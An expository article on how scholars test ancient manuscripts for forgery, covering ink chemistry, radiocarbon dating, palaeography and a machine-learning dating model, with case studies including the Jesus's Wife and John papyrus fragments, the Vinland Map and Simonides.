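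The same thing happened a year later. Christian Askeland had argued that one person wrote both the Jesus's Wife fragment and the John fragment, so if the John fragment was a fake, the other must be too. Yardley then said that newer measurements strongly confirmed that the inks were different. The Independent's *New evidence backs papyrus suggesting Jesus had a wife* was wrong to report that the early results ruled out Askeland's theory, because one person can use two inks.

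### Can Raman spectroscopy date carbon ink?

Krutzsch and Rabin (2015), two Berlin specialists, reviewed the laboratory reports in *Material Criteria and their Clues for Dating*. They confirmed that the papyrus was ancient but judged the tests of little or no value for dating the writing. In a passage that Grondin quotes in *On the Limitations of the "Ink Test"*, they asked how Raman spectroscopy could distinguish an ancient lamp-black ink from a modern one made the same way.

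A group at Columbia and New York University reported that carbon ink changes as it ages. In *Characterizing the age of ancient Egyptian manuscripts through micro-Raman spectroscopy*, Goler, Yardley and colleagues (2016) examined 17 manuscripts whose own texts gave dates from the fourth century BC to the tenth century AD. Carbon's Raman spectrum has two broad peaks. The D peak comes from disorder in the carbon, and the G peak comes from its regular, graphite-like structure. The group measured 20 to 40 spots on each manuscript and calculated the height of the D peak relative to the G peak.

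The ratio was lower in older manuscripts. The straight line that best fitted the data was:

ratio = 1.40 + 0.000272 × year

Years BC count as negative, so the line gives a peak ratio of about 1.33 for a papyrus of 258 BC and about 1.63 for one of AD 850. The widths and positions of the two peaks also changed with age, and all five trends were statistically significant. Goler and colleagues suggest that oxygen slowly destroys the disordered carbon and leaves the more stable, graphite-like part. When other chemists oxidised soot at high temperature, the widths and positions of the peaks changed in similar ways, but the ratio rose with time, whereas in the papyri it fell with age. Goler's group attributes the difference to the very small crystals in ancient ink.

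The trend covers a difference of only 0.3 over eleven centuries. On the youngest manuscripts, the standard deviation between spots of ink was about 0.18, equivalent to more than 600 years on the fitted line. Averaging many spots reduces the effect of this variation, but it doesn't remove differences between manuscripts. The sample also had few manuscripts from the period that mattered most for the Jesus's Wife fragment. Only two of the 17 were later than AD 515, and their dates were uncertain by a century or two.

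The control set also lacked known forgeries. The group did measure two modern pigments, a furnace black and a charcoal, whose spectra differed considerably from each other. They acknowledge that how carbon black is made greatly affects its spectrum. A modern soot might therefore happen to resemble an ancient one.

Goler and colleagues wrote, in agreement with their critics, that their method might disprove a claim of authenticity but "cannot positively authenticate any particular writing or manuscript as ancient". They still held that it could suggest a range of dates, which scholars could then compare with the handwriting. *Dating Ancient Egyptian Papyri through Raman Spectroscopy* (2019) extended the series to 23 papyri and applied the resulting model to the Jesus's Wife and John fragments.

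Rabin and Hahn reject the dating claim. They wrote in 2020 that "there is no possibility of dating carbon inks using Raman spectroscopy", and in 2021 Rabin called the claim unsubstantiated. Their strongest example is the Jesus's Wife fragment, whose ink had looked ancient to the Columbia chemists.

Researchers at BAM, the German federal institute for materials research, tested the Columbia procedure on inks they had made to ancient recipes from pine soot, olive-oil soot and charred date seeds. *What information can Raman spectroscopy provide about pure and mixed carbon inks?* reports that they aged some samples in a chamber at 80°C and 60 per cent humidity. They could distinguish several of the inks, but saw no difference between aged and fresh samples. They also found that measuring conditions affected the spectra so much that reliable dating "seems dubious".

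Rabin and Hahn have worked at BAM, so this was not a neutral laboratory. A short time in a warm chamber may also fail to reproduce the effects of a thousand years in the Egyptian ground. The sensitivity to measuring conditions is harder to dismiss. Goler and colleagues had kept the laser and optics constant, and they noted that spectra from different lasers are hard to compare. A laboratory with different equipment would therefore need its own set of dated papyri before it could date anything. The best test would be for an independent laboratory to measure genuine papyri and known forgeries together without knowing which was which.

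### Dating the ink directly

Radiocarbon dating the ink would avoid the problem of new writing on old sheets. Fedi, Barone and colleagues (2020), in *Direct Radiocarbon Dating of Charcoal-Based Ink in Papyri*, tested whether this is feasible. They wrote on commercial papyrus with ink made from modern charcoal and gum arabic, then tried to remove the ink in a form they could date.

The gum seemed the best material for dating, but its soluble part is chemically very similar to substances that dissolve out of the papyrus, so the two are hard to separate. The group therefore removed the soluble matter and dated the remaining charcoal. The procedure was reproducible on samples weighing millionths of a gram, and the results agreed with those from larger samples of the same materials.

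The experiment, which used modern inks on modern papyrus, shows that a laboratory can recover enough charcoal to date, but a little old papyrus left in the sample could still make a new ink appear older. The test also destroys some of the writing, and the Jesus's Wife fragment had only 33 words to sample. Even a successful test would date the wood or other fuel burned to make the ink, so a forger could get an ancient date by using soot from ancient wood.

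Other researchers are studying the metals in ink. *Elemental compositions of papyrus removed from ancient cartonnage* (2023) suggests that changes in ink composition might help date papyri. But Bonnerot and Mascia (2023) examined a roll of receipts for soldiers' hay from AD 179 and found that the copper and calcium in its carbon inks varied with the scribe and the section of the roll. If inks differ that much within one document, dating by composition will need a very large collection of samples.

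Laboratories have made more certain progress in dating the writing surface. Nongbri (2025), in *New Radiocarbon Analysis of the Dead Sea Scrolls*, welcomed a study of some 30 scroll manuscripts that ran several tests on each one and described the cleaning in detail. To his knowledge, it was the first published report of a way to date parchment directly from carbon dioxide, which works with very small samples. The Arizona run on the Jesus's Wife fragment failed because the laboratory had too little material to clean properly, so being able to date smaller samples would help with papyri too.

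### The Vinland Map

Materials analysis had its clearest success with a parchment map that supposedly dated from the fifteenth century and showed Vinland, the Vikings' name for part of North America. If it was genuine, Europeans had mapped the coast before Columbus sailed. The British Museum suspected a forgery and refused to buy it from a dealer in 1957, according to Gizmodo. Yale University acquired the map and announced it in 1965.

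The Vinland Map is drawn in black lines on top of yellowish ones. Iron-gall ink can leave a yellow stain around the writing as it ages, so the colouring looked right for a medieval document. Brown and Clark (2002), in *Analysis of Pigmentary Materials on the Vinland Map and Tartar Relation*, used Raman spectroscopy and found that the black ink was carbon, which does not leave such a stain. The yellow line contained anatase, a form of titanium dioxide, which they found nowhere else on the map. Nobody could manufacture anatase until about 1923. A forger probably painted the yellow line to imitate the stain and then drew the black line over it.

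In the same year, other researchers dated the parchment to about 1434, as Scientific American reported. Both results were right, because the forger had used a genuine fifteenth-century sheet. A radiocarbon test alone would therefore have supported the map's authenticity.

Rabin and Hahn say that the Raman analysis ended a debate of more than forty years, but the debate continued. The following year, Jacqueline Olin, a Smithsonian scientist who had helped to date the parchment, proposed another explanation for the anatase, according to Scientific American's *Ink Analysis Smudges Case for Forgery of Vinland Map*. An anachronistic material proves forgery only once investigators have ruled out innocent explanations, such as later repairs, contamination or an unusual ancient recipe.

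In 2021 Yale's conservators and scientists examined the ink across the whole Vinland Map with X-ray fluorescence and found titanium and very little iron. They also found that somebody had altered a note on the back to make the map seem more authentic, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Medieval Map of North America Identified as 20th Century Forgery*. Artnet News dates Walter McCrone's first finding against the ink to 1973, 48 years earlier.

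### The Museum of the Bible fragments

Chemistry was less help to the investigators who concluded in 2019 that all sixteen of the Museum of the Bible's supposed Dead Sea Scroll fragments were forgeries. Their report came out in 2020, and Nongbri reviewed it a few weeks later in *Forgeries, Inks, and Writing Surfaces*. Some of the most telling evidence came from microscopy, which showed ink on top of sediment that had settled on the skin and, in other places, ink that had run into damaged areas or over the torn edge of a fragment. Someone had therefore written on scraps that were already ancient and broken.

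Emanuel Tov, a leading scholar of the scrolls, was not fully convinced. He objected that the investigators had not done the same tests on undisputed scrolls, and so expected readers to accept "that abnormalities abound without demonstrating what is normal". Nongbri thought he had a point. The genuine scrolls survive in fragments of perhaps 900 manuscripts, and the published studies the report used for comparison were mostly small. One covered 11 samples of black ink, another nine samples of skin, and some only one sample.

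Nongbri still considered the fragments forgeries, based on the combination of no reliable provenance, irregular handwriting, suspicious agreement with modern printed editions, and ink where there should be none, rather than on the chemical analysis. Tov's objection is weaker against the ink on torn edges than against the chemistry. A chemist needs a baseline to judge whether a mineral deposit is unusual, but an ancient scribe could hardly account for ink on a torn edge. A conservator would only need to rule out that damp had moved old ink.

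The microscope is not infallible either. The examiners of the Jesus's Wife fragment looked for ink on the lower fibres, and a forgery passed.

### What a clean result is worth

A material from the wrong period can prove that a document is a forgery. A clean result only shows that the tests have found nothing against the document. Rabin and Hahn say that this is the best that materials analysis can do even after every appropriate test. They also explain why no laboratory can issue a certificate of authenticity for an ancient manuscript. It would need standard references, certified procedures and characteristic samples, and for a unique object these rarely exist. (Watermarks in AI-generated text are one-sided in a similar way, since text without one may still come from an AI model.)

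Suppose that 96 of every 100 genuine papyri would pass a given set of tests, and that 80 of every 100 forgeries on old papyrus in soot ink would pass too. A pass is then only 1.2 times as likely for a genuine papyrus as for a forgery, and a likelihood ratio that low should hardly change anyone's opinion. These figures are invented, but any forger who uses old papyrus and soot is trying to make forgeries pass about as often as genuine papyri. Anatase in the lines of a supposedly fifteenth-century map is much stronger evidence of forgery than such a pass is of authenticity, because hardly any genuine map would contain it.

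Rabin and Hahn describe another forgery that survived laboratory examination. In 2007 a copy of Galileo's *Sidereus Nuncius* of 1610 came to light with watercolours of the moon in place of the usual etchings. Experts commissioned analyses of its paper and ink, with two genuine copies for comparison, and accepted it. According to Rabin and Hahn, the analyses had revealed oddities, which the scholars overlooked or ignored in their excitement. In 2012 a misprint exposed the forgery. The word "periodis" appeared as "pepiodis", with a joined pair of letters that no other copy had. A forger had printed the book from modern photopolymer plates.

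The *Privilegium maius* is a set of five charters, dated from 1058 to 1283, that supported the Habsburg family's claims to high rank in the Holy Roman Empire. In 1852, Wilhelm Wattenbach used anachronistic details to show that they were forged in the time of Duke Rudolph IV, who ruled Austria in the fourteenth century. Scientists who recently analysed the charters found that the inks all differed and that the seal threads had not been dyed in one bath. They could not have proved the forgery from the materials, because nobody has examined enough documents to know how inks and dyes changed over 300 years of the Middle Ages. The materials available to a forger working close to the supposed date would also not be anachronistic.

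### Laboratories and forgers

Testing can also help forgers. The age of the papyrus was the one physical fact that counted against the Jesus's Wife and John fragments. A forger who could have sheets dated before writing on them would know which ones to throw away. Rabin and Hahn therefore think easy access to radiocarbon dating could be "extremely helpful to forgers", and they report that many scientists are considering a ban on dating unprovenanced objects for antiquities dealers.

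Such a ban would hinder scholars who want to expose a fake, because they need the same service. A laboratory would therefore have to distinguish between a museum checking a purchase and a dealer preparing a sale. A museum can usually show that it already owns the object and has no plans to sell it.

Published reference data raises a similar problem. Nongbri would like a database of the inks and writing surfaces of all ancient manuscripts, which would also answer Tov's objection about what is normal. He accepts that forgers could use it to make better fakes, though knowing the ingredients would not help them keep ink off a torn edge. On balance, he still welcomes the work.

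## Dating the handwriting and comparing scribes

Palaeographers, who study old handwriting, can estimate when someone wrote a text and judge whether the same person wrote another. Both tasks need little more than good photographs, so specialists who never handled the Jesus's Wife fragment could still examine its script.

### How handwriting gives a date

Handwriting changes over time, as teachers, pens and fashions change. A palaeographer uses those changes to date a papyrus in four steps:

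1. Choose the features to compare, such as the general style, the shapes of letters that varied most over time, and the way strokes begin, join and end.
2. Look for the same features in papyri that have a date of their own.
3. Take the earliest and latest good matches as the ends of a range. Then widen the range, because a scribe who learned to write at fifteen might still write the same way at sixty.
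4. State the range, along with how close the matches are and how many there are.

Contracts, receipts and registrations often give the year they were written, but ancient books hardly ever do. According to Wasserman, in *Simonides' New Testament Papyri*, no Greek manuscript from before the eighth century has a dated closing note by its scribe. Anyone dating an earlier book therefore has to compare its handwriting with that of business documents, which clerks often wrote faster and less formally.

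A palaeographer who cannot find a dated match may instead compare the papyrus with one that was dated only by its script. The argument is circular, because the new date depends on the older estimate and repeats any error in it. In 1989 Andreas Schmidt dated a gospel fragment to about AD 175 by comparing it with two biblical papyri in the Chester Beatty collection, which had also been dated only by their script.

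Handbooks print model alphabets for each century, but these can come from undated manuscripts, which a reader may not notice. In *Palaeography, Precision and Publicity*, Nongbri (2020) checked the "second century" alphabets that one scholar had taken from two standard handbooks. Only one came from a manuscript with some independent evidence for its date, a copy of Homer from Hawara in Egypt. Edward Maunde Thompson, who wrote one of the handbooks, first dated that manuscript to the fifth century. Frederic Kenyon later moved it to the second, partly because of notes in its margins that he assigned to the third.

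### The date of P52

The best-known dispute over a palaeographic date concerns P52, a scrap of a Greek papyrus book in the John Rylands Library in Manchester, with verses from chapter 18 of John's Gospel. It is not the John fragment, the forged Coptic papyrus from Fritz's collection. Colin Roberts published P52 in 1935, in *An Unpublished Fragment*, and dated it to the first half of the second century. Later writers commonly gave the date as "about 125" and called it the oldest surviving Christian manuscript.

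The date of P52, a fragment of John's gospel, matters to historians because the gospel must be older than any copy of it. If someone in Egypt was copying John in 125, it cannot have been written in 150. Nongbri (2005), in *The Use and Abuse of P52*, argued that New Testament scholars were using the fragment inappropriately.

Scholars have proposed very different dates for the same few lines of writing. Nongbri's 2020 article lists these among others:

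- Adolf Deissmann, a German theologian, wrote in December 1935 that the fragment came from the reign of Hadrian (117–138) and might be even earlier. Nongbri considers this assessment ungrounded.
- Karl Jaroš (2006) thought a date from about 80 onwards possible and one after 125 unlikely.
- Edoardo Crisci (2008) chose the first quarter of the second century.
- Schmidt's date of about 175 was also for P52.
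- Don Barker (2011) suggested that this style of writing lasted until the late third century. He cited a registration of children dated 26 July 292.

Nongbri argues that only papyri with dates of their own can establish the range of possible dates for P52, and that scholars must look for them in later centuries too. Roberts's latest dated match was a document of AD 153, and he admitted that only two or three of its letters resembled those of P52 while others were "radically different". Documents with later dates also have comparable writing. An Italian handbook's latest example of the style is a record of a slave sale from between 238 and 244. Nongbri concludes that P52 could date from as late as the third century, and he advises against dating it "circa" any particular year.

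Stanley Porter defended an early date in a 2013 paper. He cited the handbook alphabets and older authorities, including the papyrologist Ulrich Wilcken, who he said had narrowed the date to around 117–120. Nongbri knows of only one place where Wilcken mentioned the fragment, and there Wilcken simply agreed with Roberts's half-century date range.

The better argument for an early date is that one late example of a style does not make a late date as likely as an early one, so P52 may still belong to the period when the style was most common. But that argument requires counting the dated examples from each period and judging which of them closely resemble P52. The two dated documents Crisci found closest to P52 in handwriting come from 133–136 and 153, both later than the quarter-century to which he assigned the fragment.

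An expert's doubts can also be left out when others publish the opinion. In 1935 Harold Idris Bell and T. C. Skeat published the Egerton gospel, a papyrus with an otherwise unknown gospel text, and dated it to the middle of the second century. They reported that Wilhelm Schubart, a leading palaeographer in Berlin, thought this date as good as certain. In a letter to Bell that Nongbri found in the British Library, Schubart had written that the papyrus was undoubtedly old, but that he did not know whether anyone could safely date it before 150. He had seen similar writing in dated documents from the reign of Hadrian to that of Commodus, who died in 192. In 1987 Michael Gronewald redated the Egerton gospel to the beginning of the third century.

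The plausible dates for P52 therefore run from the early second century to at least the first half of the third. A date of 125 is possible but near the early end.

### Dating the Dead Sea Scrolls with a machine-learning model

Palaeographers of the Dead Sea Scrolls have even fewer dated pieces to work with, since only some of the oldest and youngest manuscripts give a calendar date. For the centuries in between, scholars have mostly relied on a sequence of scripts associated with the American scholar Frank Moore Cross, in which a "Hasmonaean" script gives way to a "Herodian" one. Some scripts in his scheme belong to periods as short as 30 years, though Nongbri points out that some scribes in Egypt had longer careers than that.

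A team led from the University of Groningen used radiocarbon dating to supply the missing dates. *Dating ancient manuscripts using radiocarbon and AI-based writing style analysis* (Popović, Dhali and colleagues, 2025) reports the tests on 30 scrolls. Nongbri, who had welcomed the tests, compared 26 valid results with the date ranges that the scrolls' editors had assigned from the handwriting. The ranges overlapped at least partly in 17 cases and not at all in nine. The radiocarbon dates were mostly older. Nongbri thinks that more of the ranges would overlap if palaeographers used ranges of about a century.

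Popović and colleagues then trained a model, named Enoch, to predict a radiocarbon date from the handwriting. They prepared 75 images of 24 of the dated manuscripts, with 150 to 200 characters in a typical image. Software separated the ink from the background so that the colour and texture of the skin could not influence the result. Two further programs measured the shapes of the letters and the curves along the edges of the strokes.

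The model combines these measurements by Bayesian ridge regression, which fits a trend while limiting how strongly it responds to any one measurement. It also gives a margin of error with each date. The team chose it over a large neural network because it suits small samples like theirs, and because they didn't want palaeographers to worry that the model relied on patterns learned from unrelated images.

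The researchers trained Enoch on 62 of the images and tested it on the other 13. Its predictions overlapped with the radiocarbon results by about 85 per cent. In a more demanding check, they removed one sample at a time from the training data and had the model date it. Its dates differed from radiocarbon by an average of 30.7 years, or 27.9 if they ignored small secondary peaks in the radiocarbon results. By comparison, one of the first attempts to date Greek papyri from images had an average error of more than a century, according to *A New Framework for Error Analysis in Computational Paleographic Dating* (2024).

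The team next had Enoch date 135 scrolls that had no radiocarbon dates. Palaeographers judged 107 of the predictions, or 79 per cent, to be realistic. They considered 13 too old and 11 too young, and could not decide about four. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with radiocarbon, because the palaeographers were authors of the article and were assessing predictions the model had already made. A stricter test would have had outside specialists date the scrolls first, without seeing Enoch's answers.

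### Criticism of the model

The sharpest criticism concerns 4Q114, a scroll with part of the Book of Daniel. Its radiocarbon range is 230–160 BC. The chapters it contains refer to the desecration of the Jerusalem Temple in 167 BC, so most historians think they were written no earlier than that. Christopher Rollston argued from this in Bible History Daily's *Can AI Date the Dead Sea Scrolls?* that Enoch's dates are "much too high", meaning too old. But the range he cited was the radiocarbon date, which the researchers used to train the model. It also includes a few years after 167, so the scroll could be a very early copy.

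Rollston's objection still matters, because Enoch would inherit any error in the radiocarbon dates. Its average error of about 30 years could not reveal a bias in those dates, since the researchers measured that error against radiocarbon too. Torleif Elgvin, a scrolls scholar who commented on Nongbri's post, suspected that the dates were generally too early because samples from the Levant are difficult to calibrate. Nongbri replied that the newest calibration curve corrects at least part of that problem, and that the three measurements for the Daniel scroll were only 24 years apart. Their agreement rules out large random errors, but a shared bias would affect all three equally. Elgvin remained sceptical about the nine scrolls whose radiocarbon and handwriting dates did not overlap.

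Other scholars welcomed the attempt. Yonatan Adler, an archaeologist at Ariel University, told Bible History Daily that contradicting what scholars have always thought was not a good reason to reject the results. Jonathan Ben-Dov of Tel Aviv University asked whether the study was reliable enough to justify revising the whole chronology of the scrolls. In Smithsonian Magazine's *The Dead Sea Scrolls Changed Our Understanding of the Bible*, Popović says the model is useful in practice because nobody can carbon-date all of the roughly 1,000 scrolls.

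### Could the model expose a forger?

Enoch could not expose a forger who copied an old script well. It examines only the shapes of the ink and can place a manuscript only between about 300 BC and AD 200, so it cannot give a modern date. A skilful modern copy of a scroll from 100 BC would get a date of around 100 BC. A clumsy copy would also get an ancient date, and though the margin of error might be wide, it is also wide for some genuine scrolls.

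To detect forgeries, researchers would have to train a different model on both genuine scrolls and known fakes. The forged fragments that came onto the market after 2002 could provide some examples, but many would contain far fewer than the 150 to 200 characters in Enoch's images.

### Comparing two scribes

To decide whether one person wrote two texts, an examiner compares the same letters in both, looking at the order and direction of strokes, the spacing, the pressure and the width of the pen. Two samples from one writer never match exactly, and two scribes with the same teacher can write almost alike, so the examiner has to judge whether the differences are larger than one person's normal variation.

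The Great Isaiah Scroll from Qumran is a difficult case because its writing looks nearly uniform. Popović, Dhali and Schomaker (2021), in *Artificial intelligence based writer identification generates new evidence for the unknown scribes*, used pattern recognition to compare its columns and found a break in the series, which they attributed to a change of scribe. Enoch later dated both halves to between 180 and 100 BC. The two scribes therefore seem to have been contemporaries, and dating alone would not have separated them.

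### The same hand in two forgeries

The most important scribe comparison in the Jesus's Wife affair began in April 2014, when Christian Askeland noticed photographs of the John fragment in a longer version of the ink report on Harvard's website. In *Jesus Had a Sister-in-Law* (Evangelical Textual Criticism, 2014), he announced that it had "exactly the same hand" as the Jesus's Wife fragment, and the same ink and pen. The John fragment also followed the line breaks of a modern printed edition, which was strong evidence that it was fake and, if the hands matched, that the Jesus's Wife fragment was too.

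Specialists had already noticed that the handwriting on the Jesus's Wife fragment was strange. Roger Bagnall, who had judged the fragment likely to be authentic, told the Boston Globe in 2012 that the writing was ugly, with "thick, badly controlled strokes". Askeland argued in Scientific American's *"Gospel of Jesus's Wife" Shown to Be Authentic in Tests* that the letters were too rigid, because their strokes were straight and equally thick, whereas real Coptic scribes varied the thickness and added subtle curves. Other experts doubted that the writer had used either of the usual pens of the period, the Egyptian reed pen or the Roman metal one. Harvard nevertheless counted the handwriting among the evidence for authenticity.

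Poor handwriting was weak evidence for or against forgery, because ancient Egypt had unskilled writers too. *A Lycopolitan Forgery of John's Gospel* (Askeland, 2015) quotes Bagnall's comment that nobody could confidently date a hand as rudimentary as the one in these fragments. But Bagnall could still compare them, and described them as "if not in the same hand at least extremely close".

April DeConick, a historian of early Christianity, questioned the argument while it was still new. In *What are the facts about the Gospel of Jesus' Wife?* she wrote that she could find no published comparison of the two hands, and she pointed to the laboratory's finding that the inks differed. She also asked whether a single scribe would prove forgery, since many ancient archives contain several texts by the same person.

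Her first objection was fair when she made it, but Askeland soon answered it. *A Fake Coptic John And Its Implications* (Askeland 2014) exhaustively compares the surviving letters of both fragments and presents the fragments as products of the "same modern writing event". In 2015 he knew of no specialist in Coptic or Greek scripts who was inclined to dispute the match.

She was also right about the ink. Askeland overstated his case by calling the two inks exactly the same, and when readers challenged him, he replied that both were plain soot. But different inks do not rule out a single writer.

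If the John fragment is modern, DeConick's question about archives has a simple answer. One ancient scribe could have written two ancient texts, but nobody writing after the printed edition came out in 1924 could have written an ancient one. The argument therefore depended heavily on the evidence against the John fragment. It also depended on specialists recognising one writer in two small samples, and none of them had tested how often they would make mistakes with such crude writing.

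### Simonides and the limits of expertise

In the nineteenth century, Constantine Simonides sold forged manuscripts to collectors and scholars in several countries. He left more than 30 fake papyri in Liverpool, and hundreds of his letters and documents are in London (Choat and Yuen-Collingridge, 2018, *Unearthing museum fakes is critical for setting the historical record straight*). His career shows that a handwriting test depends on how much both the examiner and the forger know.

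Simonides's most successful forgery was a palimpsest, a manuscript on which a later scribe has written over an erased text. It supposedly contained a lost history of the Egyptian kings by an author called Uranius. Wilhelm Dindorf, a prominent classicist in Leipzig, paid Simonides 2,000 thalers in advance. A commission of the Berlin Academy examined the palimpsest with the help of chemists and declared it authentic. But Constantin von Tischendorf, who had studied far more Greek manuscripts than most of his contemporaries, recognised it as a forgery from its script in January 1856. The Egyptologist Richard Lepsius became suspicious because the text agreed too well with his own theories about Egyptian chronology.

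Simonides then moved to England and began forging papyri, for which experts had much less material to compare. In 1860 he claimed to have found pieces of Matthew's Gospel in the collection of Joseph Mayer, a Liverpool goldsmith. A closing note said that Matthew had dictated the text to a deacon named Nicolaus fifteen years after the Ascension, which Simonides calculated to be AD 48. The forgery had vertical lines between its columns, which Wasserman says nobody has ever seen on a real papyrus. At the time hardly anyone had seen a New Testament papyrus, and Tischendorf did not discover the first authentic one until 1862.

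Tischendorf, who had exposed the forger Simonides by his handwriting, misdated a genuine papyrus containing parts of 1 Corinthians by about three centuries. He thought it was no later than the fourth century, but scholars now assign it to the seventh. He made this error because he had no securely dated papyri of the same kind to compare it with.

The evidence that condemned the Liverpool papyri came from the sheets themselves rather than the handwriting. A committee of the Royal Society of Literature examined several of them, and one member, C. W. Goodwin, found lines of genuine Egyptian writing in the middle of an unrelated Greek text. He also noticed a pink tint and flecks of blotting paper on the surface. He suggested that Simonides had erased some ancient rolls and written on the backs of others, then pasted the sheets down to hide the other side.

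Simonides also led people to doubt a genuine manuscript. After Tischendorf announced the discovery of Codex Sinaiticus, a fourth-century Bible, Simonides claimed that he had copied it himself on Mount Athos in 1839. Scholars overwhelmingly reject the claim, but some groups still repeat it. People can believe such a claim from a known forger, especially if they already want to reject the manuscript.

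In Wasserman's view, Simonides's papyri are now rather obvious forgeries. Palaeographers know much more than they did in 1860, but so do forgers. The PapPal website lets users browse dated papyri, which helps scholars find comparison pieces and would be just as useful to a forger choosing a script to copy.

### When handwriting evidence can be trusted

Palaeographic dating works best when examiners can compare the disputed text with many independently dated pieces in the same kind of writing. Greek contracts and receipts come closest to meeting this condition. Books and scrolls rarely meet it, which is why the date range for P52 is so wide and why the Groningen team needed radiocarbon dating.

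Dating also depends on a fairly stable population of scribes who learn similar letter forms and change them gradually. If two styles were in use at once, a palaeographer who assumes that one replaced the other will produce dates that are too precise. Popović and colleagues concluded that the Hasmonaean and Herodian scripts existed side by side much earlier than scholars had thought, and Elgvin accepts that they overlapped, despite his doubts about the older dates. (AI-text detectors have a similar problem, because developers keep replacing the language models whose style the software has learned.)

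A palaeographer can catch a forger only by recognising mistakes in the imitation. Clumsy writing alone does not reveal a forgery, as Bagnall's first opinion of the Jesus's Wife fragment showed. Palaeographers could measure their error rates with a blind test on badly written ancient papyri and modern imitations. Without such figures, it is hard to convert a specialist's confidence that a hand looks ancient, or that two hands match, into a likelihood ratio.

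## Looking for copying errors and wrong language in the text

Few people can compose convincing Coptic, so a forger is likely to copy the words from a modern edition, and scholars can look for traces of that copying. A papyrus looks suspicious if it shares something with a modern edition that no ancient copy would have, such as a misprint, or if its language does not fit its age. Agreement with a known text proves nothing on its own, because a genuine fragment of John's Gospel should agree with other copies of John.

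### Every second line of a 1924 edition

The John fragment has a few verses from chapter 5 on the front and a few from chapter 6 on the back, in Lycopolitan, a regional dialect of Coptic. The wording follows Codex Qau, a copy of John's Gospel excavated from an Egyptian cemetery. Herbert Thompson published the codex in 1924, keeping the manuscript's line divisions.

Those line divisions showed that the fragment was forged. Coptic scribes left no spaces between words and often broke off in the middle of a word when they reached the margin. So two scribes copying the same gospel in columns of different widths would break their lines in different places. In his April 2014 post on Evangelical Textual Criticism, Christian Askeland reported that all seventeen line breaks on the John fragment matched Thompson's. One line begins with "re", the second half of the Coptic word for "son", because a line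 in Codex Qau begins there too.

The forger had copied only every second line. A scrap torn from the side of a page has lost part of each line, so readers expect words to be missing between one line and the next. By skipping lines, the forger produced gaps of about the right size without calculating them. The supposed original page would have had lines of about 36 letters, twice as long as those of Codex Qau.

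The forger failed to skip a line near the bottom of the back. Joost Hagen, a Coptic scholar in Leipzig, noticed the slip independently of Askeland when he counted the letters needed to fill each gap. Hagen (2014) explains in *Possible further proof of forgery* that the gap in that line should have held at least twenty letters, but the text has room for only five. The missing letters belong to a stock phrase, "they were saying that", so an ancient scribe could not have had extra words there. The slip occurs where Thompson's text continues onto the next page, with a photographic plate in between. Askeland concluded that the forger lost his place when he turned the page.

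The forger also left out a word. In John 5:30 Jesus says, "As I hear, I judge", but the fragment has no legible "judge", and the sentence makes no sense without it. Ancient scribes did drop words by accident. But a commenter on Askeland's post pointed out that a scribe who drops a word carries on with the next one, which shifts where the following lines start. On the John fragment, the next line starts exactly where Thompson's does.

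Thompson's book, *The Gospel of St John according to the Earliest Coptic Manuscript*, was easy to find. Askeland points out that a web search for "earliest Coptic manuscript" would probably turn it up. The online copy dates from 2005.

### Could the line breaks match by accident?

Suppose that each line break had a one in five chance of matching Thompson's by accident. The chance that all seventeen would match is then

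(1/5)¹⁷ ≈ 1 in 763,000,000,000

or about one in a million million. The one in five is invented, and probably too generous. A line of Codex Qau has about 18 letters, which gives a scribe more than five places to break it. But even if each break had an even chance of matching, the chance of seventeen matches would be only about one in 131,000.

The calculation is only a guide because it treats the line breaks as independent. If a scribe's lines happened to be exactly twice as long as those of Codex Qau, one match would make the next more likely. The calculation also covers only accidental matches. An ancient scribe who deliberately kept the line divisions of an older manuscript could match all seventeen without seeing a modern edition.

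Other evidence rules out such a scribe. He would have had no reason to write one very short line at the point where a twentieth-century book has a page turn. The page would also have been too long. Since the two sides belong to one leaf, the amount of text missing between them shows the page's length. Michael Grondin, who runs a website on the Gospel of Thomas, calculated that it would have had more than 60 lines, compared with 33 to 37 in Codex Qau.

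The scribe would also have needed access to Codex Qau, or to a manuscript with the same line divisions. The excavators dated the codex to the late fourth century, and according to Thompson the cemetery was last used in Roman times. The papyrus of the John fragment is from the seventh century at the earliest. Gold coins from no later than 361, buried up to 30 metres away, are consistent with an early burial of the codex but do not date it exactly.

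### A dialect that had died out

The John fragment's language does not fit the age of its papyrus either. Two laboratories dated the sheet by radiocarbon, one to 680–880 and the other to 640–800. According to Askeland, Lycopolitan and the other minor dialects are missing from the many Coptic documents that survive from the sixth to eighth centuries. The scribe would therefore have used a dialect that seems to have gone out of use at least a century earlier.

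This argument is strong but not conclusive on its own. Monks in many countries have copied old books in languages they no longer spoke, so the absence of Lycopolitan from documents does not prove that nobody copied a Lycopolitan book.

The fragment also has "ebol", the word for "out" in Sahidic, the main literary dialect, where Codex Qau has the Lycopolitan "abal". The Coptic scholar Alin Suciu was the first to point this out. This spelling is weaker evidence than the line breaks, because some ancient Lycopolitan texts also have Sahidic features.

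### A patchwork from the Gospel of Thomas

The Jesus's Wife fragment was supposed to come from an unknown gospel, so it could not match an edition line by line. Scholars instead compared its phrases with the Gospel of Thomas, a collection of sayings of Jesus that survives complete in only one manuscript, a Coptic book from Nag Hammadi in Upper Egypt. Within weeks of Karen King's announcement in 2012, the New Testament scholar Francis Watson argued that somebody had assembled the fragment's text from pieces of Thomas. Andrew Bernhard developed the case and identified the online edition the forger had used.

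Simon Gathercole's contribution to the 2015 articles in *New Testament Studies*, also titled *The Gospel of Jesus' Wife*, compares all eight lines on the front with Thomas:

| Line | Words on the fragment | Saying in Thomas | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "My mother gave me life" | 101 | "True" is missing before "mother", and one letter before "life" |
| 2 | "The disciples said to Jesus" | 12, 18, 20 | None |
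| 3 | "Mary is [or is not] worthy of it" | 114 | Shares only the name and the idea of worthiness |
| 4 | "Jesus said to them, my wife" | 14, 22 | "My wife" is added |
| 5 | "She will be able to be my disciple" | 55, 101 | "She" for "he", and no "not" |
| 6 | "Evil man brings" | 45 | An extra prefix and a misspelling |
| 7 | "I am with her" | 30 | "Her" for "him", a change of one letter |
| 8 | "An image" | 50 | None |

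Some of these matches are weak. "The disciples said to Jesus" is ordinary Coptic, and Gathercole does not treat it as proof. The match in line 5 is much stronger, because Coptic has several ways to say that someone can be a disciple, and the fragment has the same construction as Thomas. In the Coptic version of Luke, Jesus makes similar statements in different constructions.

Line 6 contains a blunder. Coptic has one verb prefix for what a person habitually does and another for what a person habitually does not do, and the forger seems to have used both on one verb, roughly as if an English sentence read "an evil man does doesn't bring". Some readers avoided the problem by taking the word as a different verb, meaning "to swell". But "brings" appears three times in saying 45 of Thomas, where the forger would have found the phrase about the evil man.

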